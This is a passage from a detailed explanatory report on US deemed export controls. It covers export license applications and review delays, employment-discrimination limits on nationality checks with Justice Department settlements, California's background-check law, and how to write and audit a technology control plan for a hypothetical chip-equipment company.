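The second employee's result depends on UK permanent residency, which people generally lose after two years abroad. An engineer who has moved to California may not notice the loss, but would then count as Indian again. That changes little here, because TSR and STA cover India too. If a Chinese citizen lost UK residency, however, a release that had been permitted without a license would need one, so a company should recheck such statuses periodically.

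The green card holder is exempt from both rules, whatever their birthplace or passport, and so is the Russian who has been granted asylum. An applicant whose asylum claim is still pending is not yet protected, so they would count as Russian and need a license for the 3E001 procedure, because neither License Exception TSR nor STA covers Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns employers that anyone relying on protected status must meet all the conditions in the immigration statute.

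### Applying for the license

Of the five, only the Chinese engineer requires a license application to BIS. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, BIS asks for a form, a letter of explanation and a resume. These guidelines cite section numbers from before the 2016 rewrite of the EAR, and BIS has since issued a newer version. According to Mondaq's *BIS issues new guidelines for preparing export license applications involving foreign persons*, BIS will return any application with too little information.

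The resume lists the engineer's place of birth, any other citizenships, every school and degree, every job since graduation with a short description of the tasks and skills, and any military service with dates, rank and activities. The employer must explain any gaps and can add special considerations, such as unusual skills the company needs.

The letter gives the engineer's passport and visa details, home address, and each work location. It lists the technology by ECCN, explains how the engineer will receive it, and describes the company's safeguards against access to anything else. It also states precisely what the engineer will do with the technology, on which products and with which colleagues, which the guidelines call critical. On the form, "for research purposes" is too vague a description of the end use. Applicants also enter the value of the export, usually one dollar per person.

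A BIS licensing officer then reviews the application. According to Scott's description of export licensing in general, the officer checks that the application is complete, validates the names and addresses, and confirms that the ECCN matches the item's description. The officer also checks that the stated end use is plausible and that the recipient is permitted to receive the technology. BIS's enforcement staff may add a recommendation, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application. A senior licensing officer signs off last.

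If the agencies disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which includes all four departments, and can then go to a committee of assistant secretaries. According to BIS, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023, equal to 1.6 percent of the number of applications processed that year, and 45 went on to the higher committee.

BIS's stated policy is to approve a deemed export application if the licensing policy for the technology allows its export to the person's home country, there is no "unacceptable risk" of diversion to unauthorized uses or users, and the applicant agrees to the license conditions. The first condition depends little on the individual, because BIS applies the same policy to a Chinese engineer as it would to a shipment to China.

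Only the second condition concerns the individual employee, and it is why the application requires a detailed resume. The guidelines don't define an unacceptable risk. Presumably a reviewer would worry about past work for a Chinese military laboratory, or an unexplained two-year gap in the resume. The diversion assessment therefore partly overlaps with the substantive contacts test, but a government officer makes it instead of the employer, mostly from documents.

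### What a license allows

A license gives the engineer less access than a US colleague has. The standard conditions from BIS limit the release to the minimum the engineer needs for the job described in the application, and anything further needs prior approval. Before the first release, the company has to explain the conditions to the engineer in writing, and the engineer has to certify that they understand them and won't pass the technology on without authorization. The company must also set up procedures to enforce the limits and record when the engineer changes visa, gets a green card, or leaves.

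A second, longer set of conditions covers chip technology. It bars access to technology for designing or making lithography equipment, to radiation-hardened chips, and to chip technology more advanced than the 65-nanometer generation, which manufacturers reached about twenty years ago. BIS can vary its conditions from case to case, so these may not match what it now attaches to a license, but they show how precisely it can specify which parts of an engineer's job a license covers.

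Under the standard conditions, a license lasts two years, provided the engineer keeps a valid visa. An initial H-1B visa can last three years, so an employer may have to apply for another license before the visa expires. A company that expects a long review should apply well before the first license runs out.

### Working while the application is pending

The engineer can start the job before the license arrives, as long as nobody releases the controlled technology to them. Until then, they can work with published information, EAR99 technology, and anything else that needs no license for China. They can run the compiled control program but can't read its source code, and they can help build the controlled machine using know-how that isn't "required" for its controlled features. How much useful work this leaves depends on the team. A software tester might hardly notice the restriction, while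 a process engineer might have little to do.

The employer has usually already told the government whether a foreign employee needs a license. To petition for an H-1B worker, it must complete an export control certification on Form I-129, according to *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, an alert from the law firm Buchalter (Upadhyay, 2026). The employer certifies either that the worker needs no license for the technology or that one is necessary and the company will obtain it before giving the worker access. The company therefore has to classify its technology before it files the petition. If it certifies that no license is needed without checking, it may have made a false written statement to the government.

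### Approvals and delays

BIS's *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* has separate statistics on deemed export licenses going back to 2014, and the latest series BIS listed in April 2024 covered 2018 to 2022. The more recent totals that follow combine all types of export license, so they are only a rough guide to how applications for employees fare.

In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. Because applications were returned much more often than denied, it is worth taking care over the resume and the letter. The approval rate for China seems to have been lower. Scott counted 24,048 decisions on exports to China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and 17,801 approvals, or about 74 percent if both figures count applications the same way.

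Reviews have slowed since then. The average review took 38 days in fiscal 2023. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the average was 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. BIS called this pace expeditious because the average stayed well below the 90-day benchmark in the law despite a 43-day government shutdown. Most of the slowdown happened by the end of 2024, before the changes that companies now complain about.

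However, the average probably understates the wait, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application that has sat untouched for a year isn't counted, and such cases appear to be common. In February 2025, licensing officers put some applications on hold during a policy review by the new administration, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). A later Bloomberg story, published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, described an instruction to suspend all license processing and a pause that lasted for months.

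The delays continued into 2026. On July 29, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. The law requires the government to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. Warren noted that the department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff and asked whether the Operating Committee still met regularly. If it doesn't, applications on which the agencies disagree can't move forward.

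There is less evidence on deemed exports, and most of it comes from companies and their lawyers. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) lists difficulties in bringing foreign employees on board among the effects of the past year's delays. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, surveyed 31 companies in July 2026, and 35 percent complained of delays in deemed export licenses (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). Some described rejections they considered unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals, and research projects they could no longer fully staff.

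The survey is small, and its respondents want looser controls. The 35 percent probably represents seven companies, since only 20 seem to have answered that question. The answers about waiting times for all licenses are harder to dismiss, because companies can look up the dates. Two-thirds of the companies had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. A new employee whose application took that long could spend most of a three-year visa without access to the technology.

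## Checking nationality without breaking employment law

Federal employment law usually forbids employers to reserve controlled work for US citizens, even to avoid a wait of that length. Export law requires an employer to find out a worker's nationality before showing them a controlled file, while the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) limits how the employer may ask and what it may do with the answer.

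Congress passed 8 U.S.C. 1324b in 1986. According to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*, it was part of a compromise that also introduced penalties for hiring unauthorized immigrants. The easiest way for employers to avoid those penalties would have been to turn away anyone who seemed foreign, and the deemed export rule gives technology companies a similar incentive.

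### Whom the law protects

The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020) bars employers with more than three employees from discriminating by national origin when hiring or firing anyone authorized to work. Where the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers the same discrimination, that law applies instead. Section 1324b also bars discrimination by citizenship status, but that ban protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders, so it doesn't cover an engineer on an H-1B visa.

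Everyone protected by the ban on citizenship discrimination can read controlled technology without a license, because the export rules don't count them as foreign persons. The two laws therefore conflict less than employers tend to think. A company that advertises a job for "US citizens only" turns away refugees and green card holders for whom it would never have needed a license. However, a green card holder who doesn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible loses the protection against citizenship discrimination, but can still read controlled technology without a license.

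An employer may limit a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Department of Justice's fact sheet for employers, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), says that the export rules do not require it, though employers have often assumed they do, because neither the ITAR nor the EAR contains any hiring requirements.

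The statute also lets an employer prefer a US citizen over a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. The employer can use this exception only after comparing the candidates, so it can't justify an advertisement that keeps non-citizens from applying.

A policy of hiring only US persons carries less legal risk because it excludes only visa holders, whom the ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect. But they can still complain of national-origin discrimination, and the risk grows if the company makes exceptions for British engineers and not for Chinese ones. The export rules offer little defense here either, since they don't require such a policy.

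### Employers that misread export law

In 2017, the international law firm Clifford Chance excluded non-citizens and US citizens with a second nationality from a document review project that involved ITAR material. The firm may have been thinking of the ITAR rule that counts every nationality a person has held, but that rule applies only to foreign persons, and a US citizen with a second nationality is not a foreign person. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Immigration-Related Discrimination Claim Against International Law Firm*, the restriction affected 36 positions, and the firm removed three people because of it. In 2018, the firm agreed to pay a $132,000 penalty and offer the three their lost wages.

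The firm told investigators that it had tried in good faith to comply with the ITAR. In its *Settlement Agreement*, the Department of Justice took the position that the statute has no good-faith exception. The agreement also required the firm's Washington office to log each client request to restrict staffing by citizenship, along with the law or contract language behind it. A similar log could be useful to any company whose customers ask for citizens only.

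Honda Aircraft, which makes business jets, published at least 25 job postings in 2015 and 2016 that were open only to citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and green card holders. Including green card holders is closer to what the law requires, but it still leaves out refugees and people with asylum. Honda paid $44,626 in 2019 to settle the claim, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Immigration-Related Discrimination Claim Against Honda Aircraft Company LLC*. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, limited 12 mechanic jobs to citizens and paid $37,008. It had misread both the ITAR and its government contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Discrimination Claim Against Aerojet Rocketdyne, Inc*. An employer that relies on a contract to restrict a job should therefore find the relevant clause before writing the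 advertisement.

Until at least September 2021, General Motors required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, even though green card holders need no export license. For about two years, the company also combined its export check with the check that new employees may work in the United States. It therefore demanded particular documents from non-citizens, who had the legal right to choose which ones to show. It paid $365,000 in 2023, the largest penalty of the four, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors*.

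These sums are small for a large company, but the agreements also required training and, in most cases, monitoring. All four cases settled, so they show how the department interprets the law, but not whether a court would agree.

### The SpaceX suit and the department's position since

A suit that the Department of Justice filed against SpaceX in August 2023 might have produced a ruling. The department alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had stated in job postings that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. The department's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring* lists cooks, baristas and dishwashers among the jobs for which the company recruited, and these jobs are unlikely to have involved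 rocket designs.

The case never reached a decision on those facts. The department had brought it before an administrative law judge, and SpaceX sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that this system of judges was unconstitutional. The court halted the proceedings in November 2023, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023). In February 2025, under the new administration, the department asked to drop the case with prejudice, which means that nobody can try it again, according to FOX 4's *Dept. of Justice wants to drop lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2025). Another employer could still make the same constitutional argument.

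The Department of Justice still pursues export-related hiring cases, and its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* lists two. In January 2026 a staffing company in Florida agreed to train its staff with the export control fact sheet. In March a manufacturer and distributor in Miami agreed to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person. The department had opened that investigation itself, without a worker's complaint. It also continued to protect people with asylum. In May a property manager that had refused an employee's asylum document paid the employee $30,000 in back pay after the department investigated.

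The larger sums now come from cases about favoring foreign workers. In 2025 the Department of Justice relaunched an initiative against employers that prefer visa holders to US workers. The initiative's thirteenth settlement, in August 2026, was with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. When OpenAI sponsored foreign employees for green cards, it had to test whether qualified US workers were available. According to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left those jobs off its careers website, required paper applications by mail and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten positions. OpenAI agreed to pay $1.2 million in penalties, about twice what Clifford Chance, Honda, Aerojet and General Motors paid combined, and to set up a $2 million fund for back pay.

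An AI company therefore may not exclude refugees in the name of export control or steer jobs toward the visa holders it already employs. It should also review any job advertisements it generates with AI. In February 2026, the Department of Justice's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement* described an employer whose AI-generated advertisements were open only to people on certain visas.

### A lawful order of steps

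The San Jose company wants to hire another process engineer for its wafer-handling system. Before it advertises, it should decide whether the job requires controlled technology. The Department of Justice advises employers to run export checks only for jobs that do, and Honda had to stop asking about citizenship for other jobs under its agreement with the department.

A job advertisement can mention that the role involves export-controlled technology and that the company may need government authorization before some employees can use it. It should not state or imply that export law requires a particular citizenship.

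If the company wants to know early who might need a license, it can ask every candidate for the job one yes-or-no question: are you a US citizen or national, a green card holder, a refugee or a person with asylum? Because the question lists all the groups together, a "yes" doesn't reveal which one applies. The company should explain that it is asking only to find out whether it needs export authorization. The fact sheet doesn't say when to ask, but it is safer to wait until after the offer, because candidates rejected before then can't blame their answer. In one of the December 2025 cases on the Department of Justice list, a staffing company refused to consider a naturalized citizen who wouldn't give details of his citizenship status when he first expressed interest.

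The company does the full assessment after making the offer. A candidate who answers "yes" may have to show proof, but export rules give the company no reason to ask a green card holder where they were born or what passport they carry. Only foreign persons need to give their nationality, including past citizenships if the job involves ITAR data.

Employers have to keep the export check separate from Form I-9, on which every US employer records that a new employee may work in the country. The employee chooses which documents to show from the form's official lists, and many choose ones that don't reveal their citizenship. An employer that insists on a green card or passport for the I-9 because its export team wants a copy may break the law, even if it could lawfully request proof of status in a separate export check. The Department of Justice recommends storing the two sets of documents separately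 and writing nothing about export control on the I-9.

If the new engineer needs a visa, the company may also have to complete the export certification on Form I-129. The certification applies to H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 (transfers within a company) and O-1A (people of extraordinary ability) petitions, according to BIS and DDTC's *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011). An employer that needs an export license can file the visa petition before obtaining it, but the government can revoke the petition if the employee gets access to the technology before the license is granted. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Deemed Exports and Hiring of Foreign Nationals* (2021) recommends starting the license application at the same time as the visa petition.

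Some foreign employees can start work without the employer filing an I-129 petition. A recent graduate, for example, can work for a time on a student visa, so no immigration form prompts the company to consider export control. The deemed export rule still applies to that graduate, so the company needs its own trigger for the assessment, such as the first request for access to a controlled folder.

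These steps don't solve the problem when a Chinese candidate's license may take a year. The company can start the candidate on uncontrolled work, but it is less clear whether it can instead withdraw the offer because of the delay. The ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect a visa holder, but the candidate could argue that the real reason was national origin, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying that export law required it to withdraw the offer.

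### California's law on background checks

Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is likely to pass technology on, so a company may also want to check a candidate's ties to foreign governments. If it hires an outside investigator, state law may apply. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) singles out California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act as a hurdle because most frontier developers are headquartered in the state.

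The Act covers reports on a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. Under *California Civil Code section 1786.16*, an employer that wants such a report must first give the person a written disclosure in a document that contains nothing else. The disclosure must name the investigating agency and state the report's purpose and the nature and scope of the investigation. The person must agree in writing and can tick a box to receive a copy of the report, which the employer must send within three business days of receiving it. California goes further than federal law by requiring employers to describe the nature and scope without being asked, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to the state's employment rules.

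Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organization helps companies resist economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that this in effect prevents counterintelligence checks. He argued that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves (Lyons 2026, *Written Testimony*). He didn't say why, but presumably the worry is that someone working for a foreign service would learn what the investigators had found and perhaps how they had found it.

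The obstacle is smaller than Lyons suggested. The Act allows the checks if the candidate consents. Its duties to disclose and to share the report don't apply when an employer orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. Section 1786.16 covers reports from outside agencies, so it doesn't apply to an interview by the company's own security staff. The Act mainly affects routine vetting, which is still a real drawback because routine vetting is supposed to catch people whom nobody suspects yet.

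Lyons asked Congress to override the California statute and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. The Just Security article proposes a narrower override, limited to the state's procedural requirements and to defined sensitive jobs at AI companies. It also suggests that the government could do the vetting, keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect sources well, but an engineer could lose access because of evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen.

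California's legislature cited fairness, impartiality and privacy as reasons for regulating these agencies in the Act's opening findings (California Civil Code's *Civil Code Section 1786-1786.2* (2010)). The practical argument for the protections is that investigators make mistakes, which the person investigated can correct if they see the report. Investigators can confuse two people with the same name, or mistake an ordinary academic invitation for recruitment by a foreign government. Lyons's own testimony strengthens this argument, since it describes researchers who join Chinese talent programs without knowing that the sponsor works for the Chinese government. Such a researcher could explain what happened, and might help the company, but only after learning what the concern was.

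Asian American groups also fear profiling. Stop AAPI Hate (2025) urged Congress not to revive the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese espionage, citing concerns that federal agencies had targeted Asian American scientists by race and national origin. Those complaints are about the government, but a person under private investigation has fewer safeguards than a defendant in court and, without the California rules, might never learn of the investigation.

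Congress could let companies withhold their investigators' sources but require them to tell the person being checked what the concern is. Neither Lyons nor the Just Security article proposes this, but it would address most of the security objection. Even if Congress overrode the California Act, the federal ban on national-origin discrimination would still apply. A company that ordered foreign-influence checks only on employees with Chinese names would violate it, so companies would have to choose whom to check based on what their jobs give them access to.

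## Writing and running a technology control plan

Once a company has classified its files and worked out who may open them, it has to keep enforcing those decisions as people change teams, visas expire and new folders appear. The usual tool is a technology control plan (TCP), a set of written procedures that specify who may access controlled technology and how the company keeps everyone else from accessing it. Plans cover visitors and business partners as well as employees. ICPA's *Technology Control Plans* (2022), a guide for government contractors, mentions joint ventures and foreign experts who inspect a plant under the chemical weapons treaty.

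### When a plan is compulsory

For a commercial company, the obligation to have a technology control plan (TCP) usually comes with a deemed export license. BIS asks applicants to describe their TCP in the letter of explanation, and its standard license conditions require the employer to send BIS a copy of the access procedures. A company therefore needs a plan of some kind even if only one of its engineers requires a license.

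Defense contractors may need a technology control plan (TCP) before they apply for any license. Under a Defense Department regulation that CustomsMobile reproduced in May 2025, a site cleared for classified work must have a TCP if it employs foreign nationals or hosts them on long visits, unless the responsible agency finds the site's existing procedures adequate. The plan must cover all export-controlled information, including unclassified information. According to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan*, the State Department repeated the requirement in the ITAR partly as a reminder, and a cleared company sends a copy of the plan with its license request for a foreign employee.

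American satellites launched on foreign rockets typically need a more elaborate technology control plan. *Technology Transfer Control Plan (TTCP)*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, describes plans meant to keep a foreign country from learning anything that would improve its missiles or launchers. The agency's *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021) require companies to submit minutes and attendance lists for selected technical meetings and calls.

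A technology control plan (TCP) is optional for everyone else. DDTC's compliance guidelines suggest one for any company that holds technical data or employs foreign persons, according to Clifford Chance's *ITAR Compliance Programs* (2022). The advice makes sense under the EAR too. A company whose foreign engineers all work under license exceptions has no license condition requiring a written plan, but it may later have to prove that each engineer signed the assurance the exception depends on.

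The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan that supports a license application: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Its FAQs give only these headings, so the detail below comes mostly from templates that universities and defense agencies have published. Companies rarely publish their own plans.

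### Management commitment

In the written plan, this consists of a signed statement from a senior executive and the name of the person responsible for the plan. Texas A&M University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* gives each plan a number, a version date, a location and a responsible individual, so that an auditor can tell which rules applied on a given day. The Defense Security Service's *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)*, from the agency that then oversaw contractors' security, has signature lines for a senior manager, the site's security officer and a government official.

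A statement of management commitment is easy to sign, but the compliance officer also needs time, a budget and enough authority to close a folder the afternoon before a design review, even when the engineering manager wants it left open. If the officer reports to that manager, the statement probably won't help.

### Physical security

The Defense Security Service sample suggests escorts, badges that identify foreign nationals, and separate work areas where necessary. Tennessee Tech University's *Export Control Technology Control Plan Template* calls for a drawing of the location and a description of its doors, badges, cameras and perimeter. Colorado State University's *Technology Control Plan* (2019), a guide to filling in the form, includes model wording that confines restricted conversations to one numbered room and to people the plan covers.

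A badge that marks someone as foreign is a crude tool for a commercial company. It doesn't distinguish a German engineer who may read nearly everything from a Chinese colleague who may not, and it shows everyone in the building that both are foreign. Badges that control access by project work better. Only people on a project's list can open its lab door, and the card reader records who enters.

The company doesn't have to keep foreign engineers off the production floor. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, entering a high-containment biology lab does not by itself trigger a license requirement, and the same logic should hold for a clean room. The plan should focus on what people can read once they are inside, such as whiteboards, screens and drawings taped above a bench.

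Records of foreign visitors tend to be thin. Shipping Solutions, which sells export software, recommends logging what each foreign visitor saw and why they came. It describes an unnamed company that kept visitor logs but couldn't connect them to particular technical data, which DDTC counted as a recordkeeping deficiency. The story has no source and comes from a vendor, but the advice is sound because these details take a host only a minute to write down and will be impossible to reconstruct three years later.

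### Information security

The template from Louisiana Tech University (2019) describes the safest published arrangement, which is also the least practical. Project data stays encrypted on computers with no network connection, and the university erases or destroys the drives at the end of their lives. A lab with one project can work this way, but a hardware company whose engineers all work in one design database can't. The company usually needs a segregated server or folder, with an access group that matches the project list and a log of who opened which files.

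Plans that name a particular security technology go out of date. The Tennessee Tech template specifies a virtual private network and 128-bit SSL, an encryption protocol that engineers have since replaced, though it also allows other approved methods. It's better to name the standard the system must meet and the person who checks it. Some licenses add further conditions. For chip technology, BIS's standard conditions require the employer to monitor the engineer's use of computers above a stated power, to ensure the engineer uses them only for job-related work.

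The ITAR contain no explicit cybersecurity requirement, but Clifford Chance quotes DDTC as expecting companies to protect technical data from "cyber intrusion and theft." Most failures are routine mistakes rather than intrusions, and they go unnoticed because nothing stops working. For example, an administrator adds a whole department to an access group because one person needed a file, or an engineer saves a working copy to the general drive, where it inherits that drive's permissions.

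### Personnel screening

For each foreign person, the company records the country used to decide whether a license is needed, the license or exception that applies, what it covers and when it ends. It also checks names against the government's lists of restricted parties. The Army page recommends one generic plan with a separate annex for each individual, so the company does not have to rewrite the plan whenever it hires someone. Permission should be specific to the project as well as the person. Under the University of South Alabama's *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*, someone with a license for one project has access to that project only. ITAR Consultant, a consultant's blog, points out that the records should include contractors too.

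A company that borrows a defense template should first check the template's definitions. The Defense Security Service sample counts anyone who isn't a US citizen or national as a foreign national. That suits classified information, which green card holders and refugees generally can't see. In a commercial plan, the same definition would exclude people whom the export rules treat like citizens, and expose the company to a discrimination claim.

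Screening data also becomes outdated. An engineer may get a green card but stay restricted for another year, or may keep a working account after a visa lapses and the license ends with it. BIS's conditions require a record of these changes, but human resources learns of them first, so the plan should specify who tells the compliance officer and how quickly.

When an engineer leaves, the company closes their accounts, collects their laptop and notes the date. It should also remind them that their promise not to pass on licensed technology still applies. Contractors that handle NATO secrets must do this formally, by debriefing employees who no longer need access and having them sign a certificate.

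### Training

Under the Defense Security Service's sample plan, the company briefs both foreign employees and their colleagues. Foreign employees learn which specific information they may receive, the rules for copying and computer use, and the sanctions for a breach. Anything they need to send abroad must be in English, presumably so that the security staff can read it. Their colleagues receive a copy of the plan and a briefing on what they may share, and sign a form to confirm this. Briefing the colleagues is arguably more important, since a release often happens when a US engineer is trying to be helpful.

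For classified visits, the regulation posted on CustomsMobile forbids contractors from telling foreign visitors how much access the government has authorized, so hosts have to know the limits and keep to them without explaining them.

According to its *Security Plans* page, UMass Amherst requires everyone on a project to finish training, and the plan to be in operation, before work begins. Companies usually take a shortcut and show all staff the same slides once a year. Baker McKenzie's *DDTC Issues ITAR Compliance Program Guidelines* warns that uniform training will likely fall short of the four tiers DDTC expects: all staff, senior management, people with export duties, and the compliance team.

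In *ITAR*, a briefing from the consultancy KPMG, Brotherton observes that teaching employees to identify controlled data can be hard, and recommends marking the data. Even after good general training, an engineer may be able to define a deemed export without realizing that the rule covers the drawing on their screen. Training on the company's real files would help more than repeating the definition.

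### Self-evaluation

UMBC, a public university in Maryland, has a form for certifying each year that a project has followed its plan. The form mostly records what the signer believes. If the project's folder is open to the whole company and the project lead doesn't know it, the lead will still certify in good faith that access is restricted.

The State Department's older guidelines, *Compliance Programs*, went further and asked for periodic audits that check adherence to license conditions and measure how well day-to-day operations work. Someone from outside the project can do a useful part of this in an afternoon by logging in with an ordinary account and trying to open the controlled files. The company should record the findings and the date each fault was fixed, because having a list of known faults that nobody fixed is worse than having no list.

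### What DDTC's guidelines add

DDTC's current compliance guidelines, published in December 2022, run to 63 pages and describe a company's whole ITAR program. The TCP is one suggestion under recordkeeping. Three of the guidelines' eight elements match items on BIS's list: management commitment, training and audits. The other five are registration, classification and licensing; recordkeeping; reporting violations; risk assessment; and a compliance manual.

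DDTC's guidance is more specific than BIS's headings. DDTC expects the chief executive or another senior executive to sign the commitment statement, and the company to circulate it at least once a year for employees to read and sign. It also wants companies to include compliance in performance reviews and reward employees who raise possible problems.

The most useful addition is the part on violations, because BIS's six headings don't cover what happens when the plan fails. DDTC recommends a channel for anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, and independent, documented investigations. A company with only EAR technology would benefit from adopting all three. The guidelines aren't binding, but Clifford Chance expects companies that implement them poorly to face closer scrutiny, and perhaps larger fines, after a violation.

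### A plan for a 200-person company

Suppose the San Jose maker of wafer-handling systems has 200 employees, including 12 foreign-person engineers. One is Canadian, eight are citizens of Germany, India or the UK, and three are Chinese. Only the Chinese engineers need licenses. BIS has licensed the process engineer to read the assembly procedure and the software engineer to work on two modules of the control program. The test engineer's application is pending.

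The company makes two products. The older is a handler that connects two kinds of process tool, and sharing its know-how with any of the twelve requires no license. The newer is the controlled four-tool system.

| Employees | Two-tool handler | Four-tool handler, production know-how | Control program, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 US persons | Open | If on the project list | If on the project list |
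| Canadian engineer | Open | If on the project list | If on the project list |
| 8 German, Indian and British engineers | Open | If on the project list, after signing the assurance | If on the project list, after signing the assurance |
| Chinese process engineer, licensed | Open | Assembly procedure only | Closed |
| Chinese software engineer, licensed | Open | Closed | Two licensed modules only |
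| Chinese test engineer, license pending | Open | Closed | Closed, but may run the compiled program |

The customer's recipe for gate-all-around transistors is in a separate folder that none of the twelve can open until the officer has worked through the recipe's special licensing provisions.

Project leads need a version of the table with only names, permissions and expiry dates. The company is safer if only the few people who run the export check can see nationality. US persons also have to be on a project list to see controlled files. Export rules don't require this, but shorter lists are easier to check, and a colleague without the file can't forward it by mistake.

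### When a project is reclassified

Suppose a customer wants the older handler to serve a third kind of process tool. The control list covers handlers that serve more than two kinds, so the control applies to the new version from the first design sketches. All three Chinese engineers work on this product because it used to be open to them.

The officer first splits the folder. Know-how that the old and new versions share stays open, and only what is peculiarly responsible for the third connection moves to a restricted folder, so someone who designed the interface has to help sort the files. The Canadian can keep working as before, and so can the eight engineers under exceptions once the officer has checked that their signed assurances cover the new files. The Chinese engineers lose access to the restricted folder because neither of the two existing licenses covers the new work. The officer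 then has to make the same change to the door list, the chat channel and the recurring meeting, which are easy to forget.

It matters when the project changed. If a salesperson promised the third connection in March and the officer heard about it in May, the team may have spent two months exchanging sketches of controlled technology with people who had no license to see them. The company would have to find out who opened what and decide whether it has a violation to disclose. A question on the engineering change form about whether the change crosses a threshold on the control list would catch most such cases before anyone starts drawing.

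### What an auditor would check

Under DDTC's guidelines, an audit combines interviews, documents, access to IT systems and, where appropriate, site visits. In this company an auditor would probably start with the three Chinese engineers and compare their licenses with the access logs. The checks would include:

- whether each licensed engineer signed the certification before first opening a licensed file, and has opened nothing outside the license since;
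- whether access ended on the day the license or visa did;
- whether the eight assurances exist and are older than the access they justify;
- who else can open the restricted folders, including through old groups and shared links;
- whether former employees still have working accounts;
- whether anyone who now has a green card is still under restrictions.

The auditor would then tour the workplace and interview employees. An auditor learns more by asking a US engineer what they would do if the test engineer wanted to see an assembly drawing than by reading signed forms. Baker McKenzie reports that DDTC's sample checklist covers employees in ten functional areas, including technical roles and information technology, whose staff often control access without knowing why it matters.

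### Cost and weak points

The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that the security plans, screening records and non-disclosure agreements employers keep under section 126.18 of the ITAR take 10 hours per response, or 100,000 hours across 10,000 respondents. A full TCP must take much longer. For the San Jose company, one hour of training a year for everyone comes to 200 hours, not including any work on permission settings.

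The larger drawback is the work that people can't do or that an organization turns down. DDTC's *ITAR Compliance* (2022), a set of slides for universities, describes some that accept only fundamental research and decline projects involving defense articles. Others take these projects and adopt the required controls, which range from a responsible senior administrator to a lock on the laboratory door.

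A plan may also exist only on paper. The templates make this easy, since a company can fill in the blanks and attach the result to its license application without changing anything on its servers. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because most accounts of failing plans come from consultants and software vendors, who have products or services to sell. Access logs and dated records of repairs are better evidence that a company is running its plan than signed forms, because they are much harder to produce otherwise.

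The plans' most serious weakness seems to be that they are written as if each document existed in only one place. JD Supra's *ITAR Law and Compliance in Practice* argues that the risk now often lies less in shipping hardware than in cloud storage, remote engineering, virtual meetings and routine contact with foreign colleagues. A single drawing may be in the restricted folder, an attachment to a bug report, a chat thread and a meeting recording. The access table covers only the folder, so the test engineer, who can't open it, may still find the drawing by searching the chat for a part number. Giving each controlled project its own channels and bug tracker, with the same membership as the folder, closes most of these gaps, though it irritates the engineers somewhat.

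When employees work remotely, the plan can't rely on a secured room. Colorado State asks for a secured network when lab meetings move online, which keeps out eavesdroppers but not an unlisted colleague on the call. Even a US citizen who opens the four-tool assembly procedure on a laptop while visiting family in Shanghai has exported it to China. The company can block logins from abroad and have travelers certify what they are carrying (UMBC has a form for this), but it can't easily tell who is sitting beside an engineer working at home.

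## How violations happen and what they cost

If a plan fails and an engineer opens a file without the required license, the company can be fined even if nobody meant to break the rules. Under ECRA, the maximum civil fine per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (Crowell & Moring, 2025). That 2025 figure should still apply because the White House budget office cancelled the usual inflation adjustment for 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The Arms Export Control Act works the same way but with a higher fixed amount, which Upadhyay puts at over $1.2 million. Willful violations of either law are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison.

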